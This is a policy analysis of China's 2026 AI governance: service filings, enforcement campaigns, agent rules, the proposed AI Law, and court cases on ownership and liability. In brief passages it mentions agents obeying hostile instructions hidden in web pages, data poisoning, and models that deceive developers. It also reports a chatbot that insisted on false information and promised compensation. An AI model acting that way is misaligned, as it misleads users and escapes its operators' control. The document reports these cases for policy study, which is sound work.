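The duties continue after release. When the company discovers illegal output, it must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model, for example through further training, and report the matter to the authorities. It must run a complaints channel, protect what users type and take measures to prevent minors from becoming dependent on the service. It must also keep its keyword list and question bank up to date and repeat the security assessment after major updates. If inspectors ask, it has to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works.

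### Internal use and open weights

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If a company gave its chatbot only to its own staff, it would not have to file the service or pass the tests, though laws on personal information, data and employment would still apply. If it later gave customers access, it would have to file the service.

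The exclusion makes sense for rules meant to protect the public from harmful content. It also lets a developer run its most capable unreleased model inside the company without any of these checks, including as an agent with access to internal systems.

The rules are less clear for a company that only publishes open weights. The Interim Measures regulate anyone who provides a service, including through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use a model. They do not expressly cover publishing weights for others to download. A company that also ran a public demonstration of the model would clearly be providing a service, and one that helped customers generate media could count as a technical supporter under the deep synthesis rules. Otherwise, whoever deploys the model has most of the obligations.

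That arrangement lets the CAC hold somebody responsible for each public service in China. It does little about users abroad, or about private users, who can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and switch off the labels.

### How many services have filed

According to the CAC's notice, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 applications that call a filed model had completed the local registration by 31 October 2026. Earlier totals are in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* for 2024 and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* gives the February 2026 count, the last before the NPC approved the Plan.

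| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the eight months after February, filings rose by more than half and registrations almost doubled. The faster growth in registrations suggests that more companies are building on other firms' models. New registrations also rose from 133 in July and August, as reported in Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), to 224 in September and October, according to the CAC.

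Algorithm registrations are harder to count because the CAC publishes them in successive lists, separately for recommendation and deep synthesis algorithms, and gives no running total as it does for generative AI. One company can register several algorithms, and one chatbot can appear in both systems, so adding the figures together would not give the number of products.

The filing totals show that companies use the procedure and that the CAC can process a growing number of cases. They do not include how many applicants the CAC rejected, how long applicants waited or how often the CAC required changes to a model, so a rising total could reflect either a demanding review or a quick one.

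### What enforcement catches

The CAC's Qinglang campaigns produced the largest enforcement figures. According to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), a 2025 campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 3,500 products in about two months, removed over 960,000 items of content and closed more than 3,700 accounts. Its targets included face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, and content without the proper labels. In Shanghai alone, the authorities took down some 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Unregistered services were among the six types of violation they looked for.

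The 2026 campaign was much larger. The law firm Merits & Tree summarises the official results in *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). Between April and early July, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed over 6 million items and penalised more than 26,000 accounts. They also removed over 1,300 AI-related goods from sale and took down nine open-source datasets. This first phase targeted failures to file or register models, weak content filters, missing labels and data poisoning (planting misleading material where a model will learn from or retrieve it).

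A second phase targeted misinformation, violent content, impersonation and harm to minors. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives figures published on 1 September that seem to cover this phase: 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps.

The 14,000 products in the first phase are more than six times the number of services and applications that had completed filing or registration by October. This suggests that a large part of the market lies outside the CAC's lists, although the 14,000 include small websites and agents made by individual users, many of which may not have needed to file. The official summary does not break the total down by violation, so nobody outside the CAC can tell how many had skipped the filing.

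The totals also don't show that compliance is getting worse, because a fourfold increase in products could reflect a bigger market, a longer campaign or more thorough inspections. The figures would be more useful if the CAC published how many products it had checked and how many offenders returned.

Between campaigns, the authorities have enforced the labelling rules in smaller actions. Merits & Tree's November 2025 issue lists a case against a group of apps that broke the rules, and its February 2026 issue lists action against people who spread false information without AI labels. Privacy enforcement has also reached leading developers. The OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) records that in May 2025 a state cybersecurity centre named 35 apps, including the chatbots of Zhipu and Moonshot AI, for collecting personal data illegally.

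### What "improve" could mean

The Plan does not define "improve", so the best evidence of what officials intend is what they have done since March 2026. They have mainly extended the rules to more products, with less sign of greater transparency or of requirements that vary with risk.

#### More devices and services

In July 2026 the CAC announced the first seven filings for generative AI services that run on phones instead of on company servers. Jinrongjie's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) lists Apple Intelligence and services from Huawei, vivo, Xiaomi and Nubia. The other two are from OPPO and Samsung. Three more on-device services completed the filing in September and October.

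The CAC applied the 2023 Measures to on-device AI services without issuing a new regulation. This extends the Measures in practice, because a model on a phone can answer without sending anything to a server where the provider could filter or record it. Testing before release therefore matters more for these services.

China has also written rules for particular uses. Han Kun (汉坤, 2026) describes a set of measures from the spring that includes rules on human-like chatbots, procedures for ethics review and draft rules on digital humans. Han Kun sees them as a shift from general principles to detailed rules for specific kinds of risk.

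#### Agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued implementation opinions on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the document as part of carrying out AI Plus, and Huanqiu's *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* (2026) calls it China's first set of norms for agents.

Huanqiu's commentary gives a reason for treating agents separately from chatbots. A chatbot's mistake produces a bad answer, but an agent may have permission to operate a computer, trade or control equipment, so it could place the wrong order, shut down a machine or leak private data. The commentary also cites OpenClaw, an agent that spread widely in 2026, as an example of a system that could launch cyberattacks if given malicious instructions.

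The Opinions call for product norms, risk prevention, better governance and industry self-regulation, but as opinions they do not bind developers. They are also partly an industrial policy. Their title pairs "standardised application" with "innovative development", and Tang (2026), in *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents*, emphasises promotion.

China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the Opinions came just over two weeks after the authorities blocked the foreign takeover of Manus, a Chinese-founded agent company. It interprets the decision as a sign that the government regards agents as strategically sensitive.

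More specific measures have followed. In June, the market regulator held a press conference on standards for connecting agents, according to Merits & Tree's June issue. In November, China.com.cn's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reported that the industry ministry would tighten control over which devices with agents may connect to telecoms networks. People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) compared this to requiring agents preinstalled on phones to get a certificate before starting work. Phones already need a network-access licence, so the ministry could use the licensing process to require tests of how an agent uses other apps and personal data.

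At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant, also launched a voluntary pact on developing AI agents. According to Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026), it covers trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them. A shared method for identifying agents would help both companies and regulators, but the pact depends on its members' willingness to follow it.

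Some binding rules already apply to agents. The 2023 Measures cover agents that talk to the public through a generative model, and the Shanghai authorities removed thousands of agents in 2025. The rules on human-like chatbots also cover agents that offer sustained emotional interaction, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew their custom-agent features on the day those rules took effect. Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) quotes Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University as saying that agents for work, study or customer service fall outside the chatbot rules.

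The standard test covers what a model writes in reply to questions, which leaves a gap for agents that carry out tasks. An agent could answer all 1,000 questions acceptably and still delete the wrong files or obey a hostile instruction hidden in a web page. To improve security assessment for agents, the CAC would need tests in which assessors observe how the system uses tools and permissions.

#### Transparency

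Chapter 14 lists registration, "transparency management" and security assessment, and transparency management is the least developed of the three. Users can learn that an algorithm is operating, read a short description of it and look up the number of a filed model. The CAC also requires apps to display the model's name, so people can see, for instance, when two differently branded apps use the same model.

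The public lists identify services and providers but don't show how models performed in their tests, pass rates, known weaknesses or the reasons for a decision. Publishing a summary of each security assessment would be a modest improvement. Companies might object that detailed results would help people evade their filters, but the CAC could still release overall scores or the number of applications it had sent back.

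#### Tiering by risk

Stricter rules for riskier systems would be a larger change. Chapter 14 calls for building mechanisms to adjust technical standards and for "graded management" of how technology is applied (技术应用分级管理). The verb *goujian* ("build") suggests a new system. The 2023 Measures already provide for supervision by category and grade, but this has had little effect on the tests.

Current rules distinguish AI services mainly by whether they are open to the public, whether they might influence opinion, and who controls the model. None of these is a good measure of possible harm. A recipe chatbot built on a fine-tuned model goes through the full filing. A far more capable agent could need only local registration if it calls someone else's filed model, or neither if a company uses it internally.

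Grading could also reduce the burden on companies. The CAC could "optimise" filing and assessment, as called for in the AI Plus Opinions, by giving low-risk services a quick check and spending the time saved on the others. The effect on safety would depend on how officials defined "low risk". If they defined it as unlikely to cause political trouble, a tool with dangerous technical abilities might get the quick check.

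### Content control and other kinds of safety

The main criticism of the system is that it exists to control information and does little about other dangers of AI. Much evidence supports this. Providers must file only if their service can influence opinion or mobilise people. The first group of test questions concerns political and other prohibited content, and the model must refuse almost all of the most sensitive ones. The CAC, which runs the system, is also the country's online censor, and it reports the success of its campaigns in posts removed and accounts closed.

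The test bank has no category for helping someone make a biological weapon or for a model that deceives its developers. The 2024 document does advise providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But this advice is general and has no test questions or pass rate.

Defenders of the system can reply that its administrative tools are useful whatever the test questions cover. The CAC knows which companies offer public models, has a contact at each, can demand tests before release and can take a service off the market. Many governments that worry about severe AI risks lack some of these powers. TC260 could add questions on cyberattacks or weapons to the standard without waiting for a new law.

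The 2026 campaign gives this reply some support. Its first phase covered data poisoning, which is a security problem as well as a content problem. In Merits & Tree's summary of company responses, MiniMax said it was detecting and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek had added checks for anomalies when it collects and prepares data. These are the companies' own measures, and the summary contains no evidence of how well they work, but they show that the CAC's pressure can reach beyond political speech.

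The reply is convincing about the CAC's powers but much less so about its tests. Question lists and keyword filters suit harms that appear in a single answer. To find out whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack, specialists need to work with it over many steps and try hard to get past its safeguards. A 90 percent pass rate would also be far too lenient for dangerous capabilities. It may be tolerable for minor inaccuracies, but a model that gave useful help with a biological weapon in one attempt out of ten would be extremely dangerous.

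The timing of the tests would also have to change. Companies file shortly before public release, by which time they may have been using the model internally for months, and publishing open weights may not require a filing at all. A system for severe risks would need to reach developers earlier and cover models that never become public services. Adding questions to the TC260 standard could not achieve that, because the 2023 Measures exclude those models.

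## Does the plan mean that China will pass an AI law?

The Plan does not commit China to a general AI law. Chapter 14 calls for improving AI "laws and regulations", which the government could do by amending existing statutes. But since May 2026 officials have promised to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation, and in July the NDRC's spokesman called it the AI Law (人工智能法), a name that the State Council had dropped from its legislative plan the year before. At the start of December 2026 China still had no such law.

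### How the AI Law came and went

The State Council's 2017 development plan for AI called for preliminary legal, ethical and policy frameworks by 2025, according to Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*. That goal did not require one comprehensive AI law. China largely met it with laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and with the CAC's departmental rules on particular AI services.

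In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became famous, the State Council "quietly announced" that it would work toward an AI Law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The State Council's annual legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the bills that ministries were preparing for the NPC Standing Committee. Bills in this group have no deadline, and the Telecommunications Law, which officials have been drafting for decades, is still among them in 2026.

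The 2025 plan no longer named the AI law and had only a general line about legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The State Council gave no reason in the plan. The change would fit Angela Huyue Zhang's account of regulators who prefer to wait for concrete harm. It came three months before the AI Plus Opinions, when the government was focused on getting companies to use AI.

Some legislators kept asking for an AI law. NPC delegates submitted 268 bills in 2025, and the legislature's committees reported on them at the end of the year. Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news about the AI law in those reports.

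### The scholars' model law

In August 2023, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, wrote its own draft of an AI law. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (DigiChina translation, 2023) has no official status, but it shows in detail how a Chinese AI law could work.

Its main device is a negative list, which in Chinese regulation means a list of activities that need approval, with everything else allowed without it. A new National AI Office would draw up the list and update it periodically. It would consider how important a product or service is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it or obtained it illegally. Developers and providers of anything on the list would need a permit, while all others would only have to file.

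An applicant for a permit would have to be a legal entity in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would also need specialists in safety and human supervision, an ethics review system, and an emergency response plan suited to the risks. The office would check the papers within 10 working days and normally decide within 45 days. If a technical upgrade or a new group of users changed the risks, the company would have to apply again. The office could suspend the permit after a major security incident and revoke it if the company failed to correct the problem in time.

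A company would need the permit before starting research and development on anything on the list, whereas the CAC's current system requires a filing shortly before public release. The law would therefore also cover models meant only for internal use. The office would choose systems by their potential for harm instead of their influence on public opinion, which is the CAC's current criterion. The scholars kept content control in Article 14, which repeats the duty to uphold core socialist values.

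The proposal has weaknesses. Developers often cannot know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so it may be hard to tell in advance whether a project needs a permit. The scholars also left the new office to decide what goes on the list, which could be long enough to put much of the industry under licensing or so short that it would add little to the present rules. The requirement that a Chinese citizen be in charge has more to do with national control than with safety.

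### AI clauses in existing laws

While the general law stalled, the NPC Standing Committee added AI to the Cybersecurity Law through an amendment that passed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state supports basic AI research and the development of key technologies such as algorithms, and promotes infrastructure for training data and computing power. The state is also to improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring and assessment, and tighten safety supervision. The article also encourages the use of AI to protect networks.

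The subject of each of these clauses is the state. Article 20 contains no specific duty for AI companies and no penalty, so developers don't have to do anything differently until the CAC writes more detailed rules. The new provisions do give the CAC a national law to cite when it writes them. Zhi Zhenfeng, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences researcher, was more enthusiastic, calling the provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).

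The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law is much more concrete. Justice minister He Rong presented it to the Standing Committee on 25 August 2026, and Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) notes that it has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles. According to People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026), a self-driving car would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules before it could go on the road. If it then broke those rules, the penalty would fall on the manufacturer or importer. Companies would also have to ensure the car's cybersecurity and data security, and could not exaggerate what its self-driving functions can do.

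This would partly settle who is legally responsible for a driverless car. However, traffic penalties are separate from compensation for an injured pedestrian, and the police ministry would still have to lead the drafting of detailed rules on violations. Xinhua did not list the revision among the laws passed at the Standing Committee's November session.

Cities and provinces are also making AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state magazine *Outlook*, describes local legislation as exploratory work for later national rules on AI safety. Guangzhou's draft, which the city opened for comment on 17 August, is typical of these laws. According to *广州拟为人工智能立法* (2026) in Yangcheng Evening News, most of the draft concerns computing power, public data, land for AI firms, and housing and medical benefits for skilled staff. The city would also run a centre to coach companies through algorithm filing.

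Guangzhou's draft would also ban a few practices, such as running self-driving or medical AI without an effective way to intervene for safety. That clause could be a useful model for national law, but a city competing for AI companies has little reason to experiment with strict rules.

### What officials promised in 2026

Official wording on an AI law became firmer during the year.

| Date | Who | Commitment |
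|---|---|---|
| 9 March | NPC Standing Committee | Strengthen research on AI legislation |
| 12 March | Justice minister | Accelerate research on AI legislation |
| March | NDRC annual report | Advance AI-related legislation |
| 11 May | State Council | Accelerate comprehensive AI legislation |
| 11 May | NPC Standing Committee | Research and drafting, with review if circumstances allow |
| 31 July | NDRC spokesman | Speed up the legislative process for the AI Law |
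| 3 November | NDRC official | Accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation |

The March statements on AI were mostly about legislative research. China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026) reported the Standing Committee's statement on AI alongside firmer commitments to "advance the formulation" of laws on finance and state assets. In Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), Minister He grouped AI with the low-altitude economy (drones and similar aircraft). The minister went further on airspace management, promising regulations within the year.

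In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, Concordia AI compared the Standing Committee's report with the previous year's and found the wording on AI practically the same, except that AI now had its own sentence. It concluded that a comprehensive AI law did not look imminent and that China was more likely to add more AI clauses to existing laws. It also expected the detailed legislative plans to be a better guide to future legislation than the March speeches.

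Those plans came out on 11 May, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported. In the preface to its plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", and to improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. This was firmer than the language used in March. But the plan's list of bills, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), has 14 to submit to the legislature and another 28 in preparation, and an AI law is in neither group, which gives it a weaker formal position than it had in 2023.

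The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) was also cautious. Its line on AI, as quoted by Legal Daily, calls for the relevant bodies to continue research and drafting but sets no date for any review. The legislature's leaders revised this plan on 20 April, more than a month after the NPC approved the Five-Year Plan, so the cautious wording was not simply left over from before the vote.

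The later statements came from the NDRC. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said on 31 July that the commission would speed up the AI Law's legislative process as part of balancing development and safety, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* adds that Jiang wanted a governance scheme with Chinese characteristics.

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC department for innovation and high technology, gave the clearest outline so far on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the foundational legislation would form the core of a wider legal system. Separate legislation would deal with data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses. Safety standards and ethical guidelines would cover an AI system's whole lifecycle. The government seems to want a framework law and specialised rules.

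Three days later the Standing Committee ended its session without passing an AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists several new and revised laws, but its only AI item is the ratification of the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Once a bill reaches the Standing Committee, it can pass quickly. The law against cross-border corruption had its first reading on 25 August and passed on 6 November, less than eleven weeks later. The planning law passed about eleven months after Zheng Shanjie's speech introducing it. An AI bill would involve more ministries and companies, so it would probably take closer to eleven months. If the State Council submitted one in early 2027, it could pass by 2028. A general AI law before 2030 is now more likely than it seemed in March 2026, but the Plan does not commit the government to passing one by then.

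### One law or many rules

In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi makes the fullest case for starting with separate rules. He argues that AI has too many uses for one statute to handle precisely, and that a law meant to cover them all could become a collection of vague principles. Short, specialised rules have let the government respond quickly to problems such as the misuse of facial recognition. Court decisions and local experiments can meanwhile give legislators examples to work from. Zhi praises Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, but it is a fair example of the vagueness he fears.

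Zhi wants a single AI law eventually, once officials better understand the technology, its uses and how well existing rules work. For the next three to five years, he recommends clearer rules on training data and liability. He also proposes moving the three systems named in Chapter 14 (algorithm filing, transparency management and security assessment) from departmental rules into a higher form of law, which would allow heavier penalties.

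Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, puts more weight on a general framework. In the same interview, Dai argues that a law should identify the values and interests that everyone in the industry must consider, and specify which bodies make which decisions and how. Dai says it should set minimum safety requirements but leave companies some room for trial and error. Dai also thinks a sound legal framework would give China more credibility abroad.

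The division of powers is a practical problem because a company that builds an agent for phones, for example, may have to deal with both the CAC and the industry ministry. The scholars' National AI Office was one answer, but established agencies have a reason to resist it because they would lose authority to it. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that the general difficulty was finding a balance between regulating AI and safeguarding it.

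Separate rules work best where an existing regulator knows the product. The traffic police can test a car against the rules of the road, and legislators can make the manufacturer responsible. Separate rules work less well for a general-purpose model that a company has trained but not released, because no single industry's regulator is responsible for it. The case for a general law is stronger for such models, provided the law creates actual duties for developers.

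Departmental rules also cannot settle basic questions of property and civil liability, because China's Legislation Law reserves the basic civil system for national laws. In Chapter 14, the government promises only to explore the ownership of AI-generated material and the division of responsibility among developers, operators and users. In the meantime, judges apply the Copyright Law and the Civil Code to cases that legislators did not have in mind.

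### Who owns what AI produces

The best-known ownership case is *Li v. Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided in November 2023. Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu, a blogger, removed the watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court had to decide whether the picture was a "work" under the Copyright Law, which protects original intellectual creations, and, if so, whose work it was.

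The court ruled for Li. Li had chosen and arranged the prompts, set the technical parameters and adjusted them after seeing early results, and the court found enough personal judgement in these choices to make the picture an original work. The model could not be the author because it is not a person, nor was the company that built it, since it had made a tool and had no part in designing this picture. Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about 70 US dollars).

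The ruling does not give copyright to everyone who types a prompt. A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, later rejected a claim over pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair made with Midjourney, another image generator, because the designer could not show enough original choices in making them. Chinese courts are not generally bound by each other's decisions, but these two are compatible because both courts looked for evidence of a person's creative contribution and found it only in Li's case.

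This approach is reasonable when two people argue over one picture, but it is hard to apply to a business that generates thousands of images a day. The company may own only some of them, depending on how much its staff did and whether anyone kept the prompts and drafts. Buyers could not easily tell which ones it owns. A statute could set a clearer threshold, or create a shorter and weaker right for material with little human input.

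### Who pays when AI causes harm

In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court decided a case brought by a user named Liang, who had asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested suing in that court. Liang did, seeking 9,999 yuan from the company behind the chatbot.

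The court dismissed the claim. An AI system has no legal personality, so the chatbot could not make a binding promise, and its words did not count as an offer from the company. The judges also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault, which liability for a defective product does not require. The company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy, and Liang had not proved an actual loss.

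The result seems fair for a wrong answer that a user could check on the university's website. It would be harsher on a patient whose clinic relied on a faulty diagnostic model, or a shop whose agent ordered the wrong goods. To prove fault, the patient or shop might need the developer's test records and the operator's settings, which they normally cannot see. The developer and operator could also blame each other, citing either the operator's changes to the model or a flaw in the model itself.

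Legislators could address part of this without a general AI law. The State Council's preparatory list for 2026 includes an amendment to the Product Quality Law, which could settle when software counts as a product and require companies to keep and disclose the records that an injured person needs. The draft traffic law takes a simpler approach to penalties. It names the manufacturer or importer in advance, so the authorities don't have to argue over which part of the software failed.

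### What developers may train on

Developers need huge amounts of text, images and other data, much of it under copyright. The 2023 Interim Measures do not specify whether copying a protected work to train a model infringes the author's rights. The Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, and AI training is not among them. Zhi considers training data the area where the lack of rules holds the industry back most.

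Another Hangzhou case shows how judges have handled the gap. A platform let users upload pictures and train small add-on models, known as LoRAs, that reproduce a particular character or style. Some users trained LoRAs of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and others used them to generate new pictures. The character's Chinese licensee sued the platform.

The Hangzhou Internet Court held in 2024 that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement, because it earned money from the service and the character was famous enough that it should have noticed what users were doing. The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the decision. The judges were more lenient about training itself, indicating that copying works to train a model could be lawful if the purpose was not to reproduce the original expression and the copying did not unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

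For developers, this means the greater legal risk comes from what a model produces. Artists may see it differently, because a model can learn from thousands of illustrations and then compete with the people who drew them without copying any single picture closely enough to infringe. The central dispute over training data is whether that counts as unreasonable harm. The Ultraman case did not settle it, because it concerned pictures of one recognisable character.

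The Plan makes a firmer commitment on training data than on ownership or liability. Chapter 12 calls for building a system for the "reasonable use" of training data, which Paul Triolo, in the DigiChina forum on the Plan, considers as important as the national datasets. The Chinese term for reasonable use, *heli shiyong* (合理使用), is also the usual name for exceptions to copyright, so planners may have in mind an exception for training. The phrase could also cover a system in which developers pay to use works. Zhi's proposals are closer to a paid system, since he wants rules on who owns data, how people trade it and how they divide the income.

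The government may not need an AI law to address copyright in AI training either. The Copyright Law allows administrative regulations to add exceptions, and the State Council's 2026 plan includes revising the regulations that implement that law. The State Council could use the revision to add an exception for AI training without a vote in the legislature, and could attach conditions such as payment or a right for authors to opt out.

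## What does the plan say about ethics, users and workers?

Chapter 14 calls for improving "ethical guidelines" (伦理准则) for AI along with AI laws. Like algorithm registration, ethics review predates the Plan. Since December 2023, Chinese universities, hospitals and companies have had to submit some AI projects to an ethics committee. Ten government departments issued more detailed review rules for AI about three weeks after the NPC approved the Plan.

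The Plan has less about the people who use AI or work with it. Chapter 14 calls for action against deepfakes, data misuse and leaks of private information. Chapter 46 has a line on protecting children online, and Chapter 41 calls for a response to AI's effect on jobs. Anyone seeking a remedy must rely on other laws, most of which predate the current AI boom.

### How ethics review works

The general rules, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), cover every field of science. Researchers need a review if they study people or laboratory animals, use human samples or personal data, or do work that may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Read literally, the personal data clause alone would apply to much AI development.

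An organisation that works on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in the field, people with a background in ethics or law, people of different genders and people from outside the organisation. At least five members must attend each meeting, and two-thirds of those present must approve a project.

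The AI version was released as a public draft in August 2025. A note on that draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the committees' task as confirming that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order".

Digital Policy Alert dates the final text to 20 March 2026, when the departments adopted it, while Han Kun gives 2 April, when they published it and it took effect. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the industry ministry's announcement on 3 April.

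#### A project under review

Suppose a company wants to develop software that adjusts hospital patients' insulin doses without a doctor approving each change. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the project leader applies to the company's ethics committee. The application describes the algorithm, data, tests and expected users, and includes a risk assessment and emergency plan. A company without a suitable committee can hire an outside "service centre" to do the review.

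The committee considers human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. For the insulin software, it would ask whether the training data covered different kinds of patients, whether staff could override a dose, and whether the logs would let investigators trace how a mistake happened. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. The project leader then has three working days to appeal.

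This project would also need a second review by outside experts, because it belongs to one of three categories on an official list:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks

A provincial authority or central ministry organises the expert panel. Under the 2023 measures, the panel has at least five experts, two-thirds of whom must agree. The company's committee makes the final decision based on their opinion. It must then normally check the project at least every six months, instead of every twelve.

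The 2023 list already included all three categories, along with four from biology and medicine. The AI measures therefore added procedures and support services, but no new category of high-risk AI.

#### How independent the review is

A developer that keeps a model inside the company does not have to file it with the CAC, but may still need an ethics review, because the measures cover research and development. But the reviewers are mostly accountable to the developer, which appoints their committee and pays for its staff and offices. The developer must let the committee work independently, though a member who blocks an important product may expect not to be reappointed.

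Outside experts could correct for this, but Article 26 lets many projects skip expert review. The review may be unnecessary if a system already goes through registration or filing under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and that process includes ethical requirements. In its explanation of the measures, the industry ministry presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption makes sense where the two checks overlap, but the CAC's test questions focus on what a chatbot writes, so a filing could replace a broader review of, for example, how a product affects its users' emotions.

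Geopolitechs describes the system as close to an administrative approval process and says companies must submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm. It also says ride-hailing and food delivery systems must have human override functions. The measures it translates contain neither requirement. They require committees to check whether a developer has taken steps against "algorithmic exploitation" and whether users can intervene in a system, which is much weaker.

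Enforcement is another weak point. The science ministry classes the 2023 measures as "normative documents", which rank below the CAC's departmental rules. Both sets of measures leave penalties to other laws. One of these laws, the Science and Technology Progress Law, lets authorities recover public research money and bar offenders from state-funded projects. Those penalties are a serious threat to university laboratories but less so to companies that pay for their own research.

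The committee does not have to include anyone who represents the patients, users or workers a system will affect. The public may report violations, but only the applicant can appeal a decision. The measures do not give people a right to read the review of a product they use.

In May 2026 the industry ministry began testing the system through a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the reasons for the programme. Companion chatbots are the clearest case of such dependence.

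### Companion chatbots

Box 10 of the Plan lists "companionship" applications (陪伴型) among the consumer uses of AI it promotes, in wording that also appears in the AI Plus Opinions. These products have an obvious market in China, where many old people live alone. But a company that earns money from conversations has a reason to prolong them, and lonely users may be the easiest to retain.

The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. It issued the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026 with four other bodies, including the NDRC and the police ministry. The measures took effect on 15 July and, as a departmental rule, bind companies directly. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen Chunyou, 2026) lists their purposes as healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and the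 rights of citizens and organisations.

#### Which services count

The December draft covered products that simulate human personality, thinking and communication, and interact emotionally with people. The final definition, in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, requires *continuous* emotional interaction. This probably excludes a customer service bot that apologises for a late parcel, but clearly includes a virtual girlfriend that asks about the user's day every evening. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as the main examples.

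School products are harder to classify. Box 10 also promotes "intelligent study companions" (智能学伴) and AI teachers, and at least one Chinese legal commentator places study agents outside the rules. But a tutor that talks to a child every night, remembers an argument with a friend and offers comfort before an exam does some of the same things as an AI companion. Companies would have an incentive to label their products "education" if that were enough to avoid the rules.

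Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object to the definition and propose a general description followed by a list of covered services. They also want separate duties for companies that serve users directly and companies that supply the technology. For instance, an app may detect that a user is in distress, while the developer of the underlying model has more control over the response.

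#### Dependence, crises and minors

The final measures include content requirements, safety assessments, steps against addiction and stronger protection for minors and elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins. The CAC's December draft would have prohibited companies from designing a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. Providers would have had to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily.

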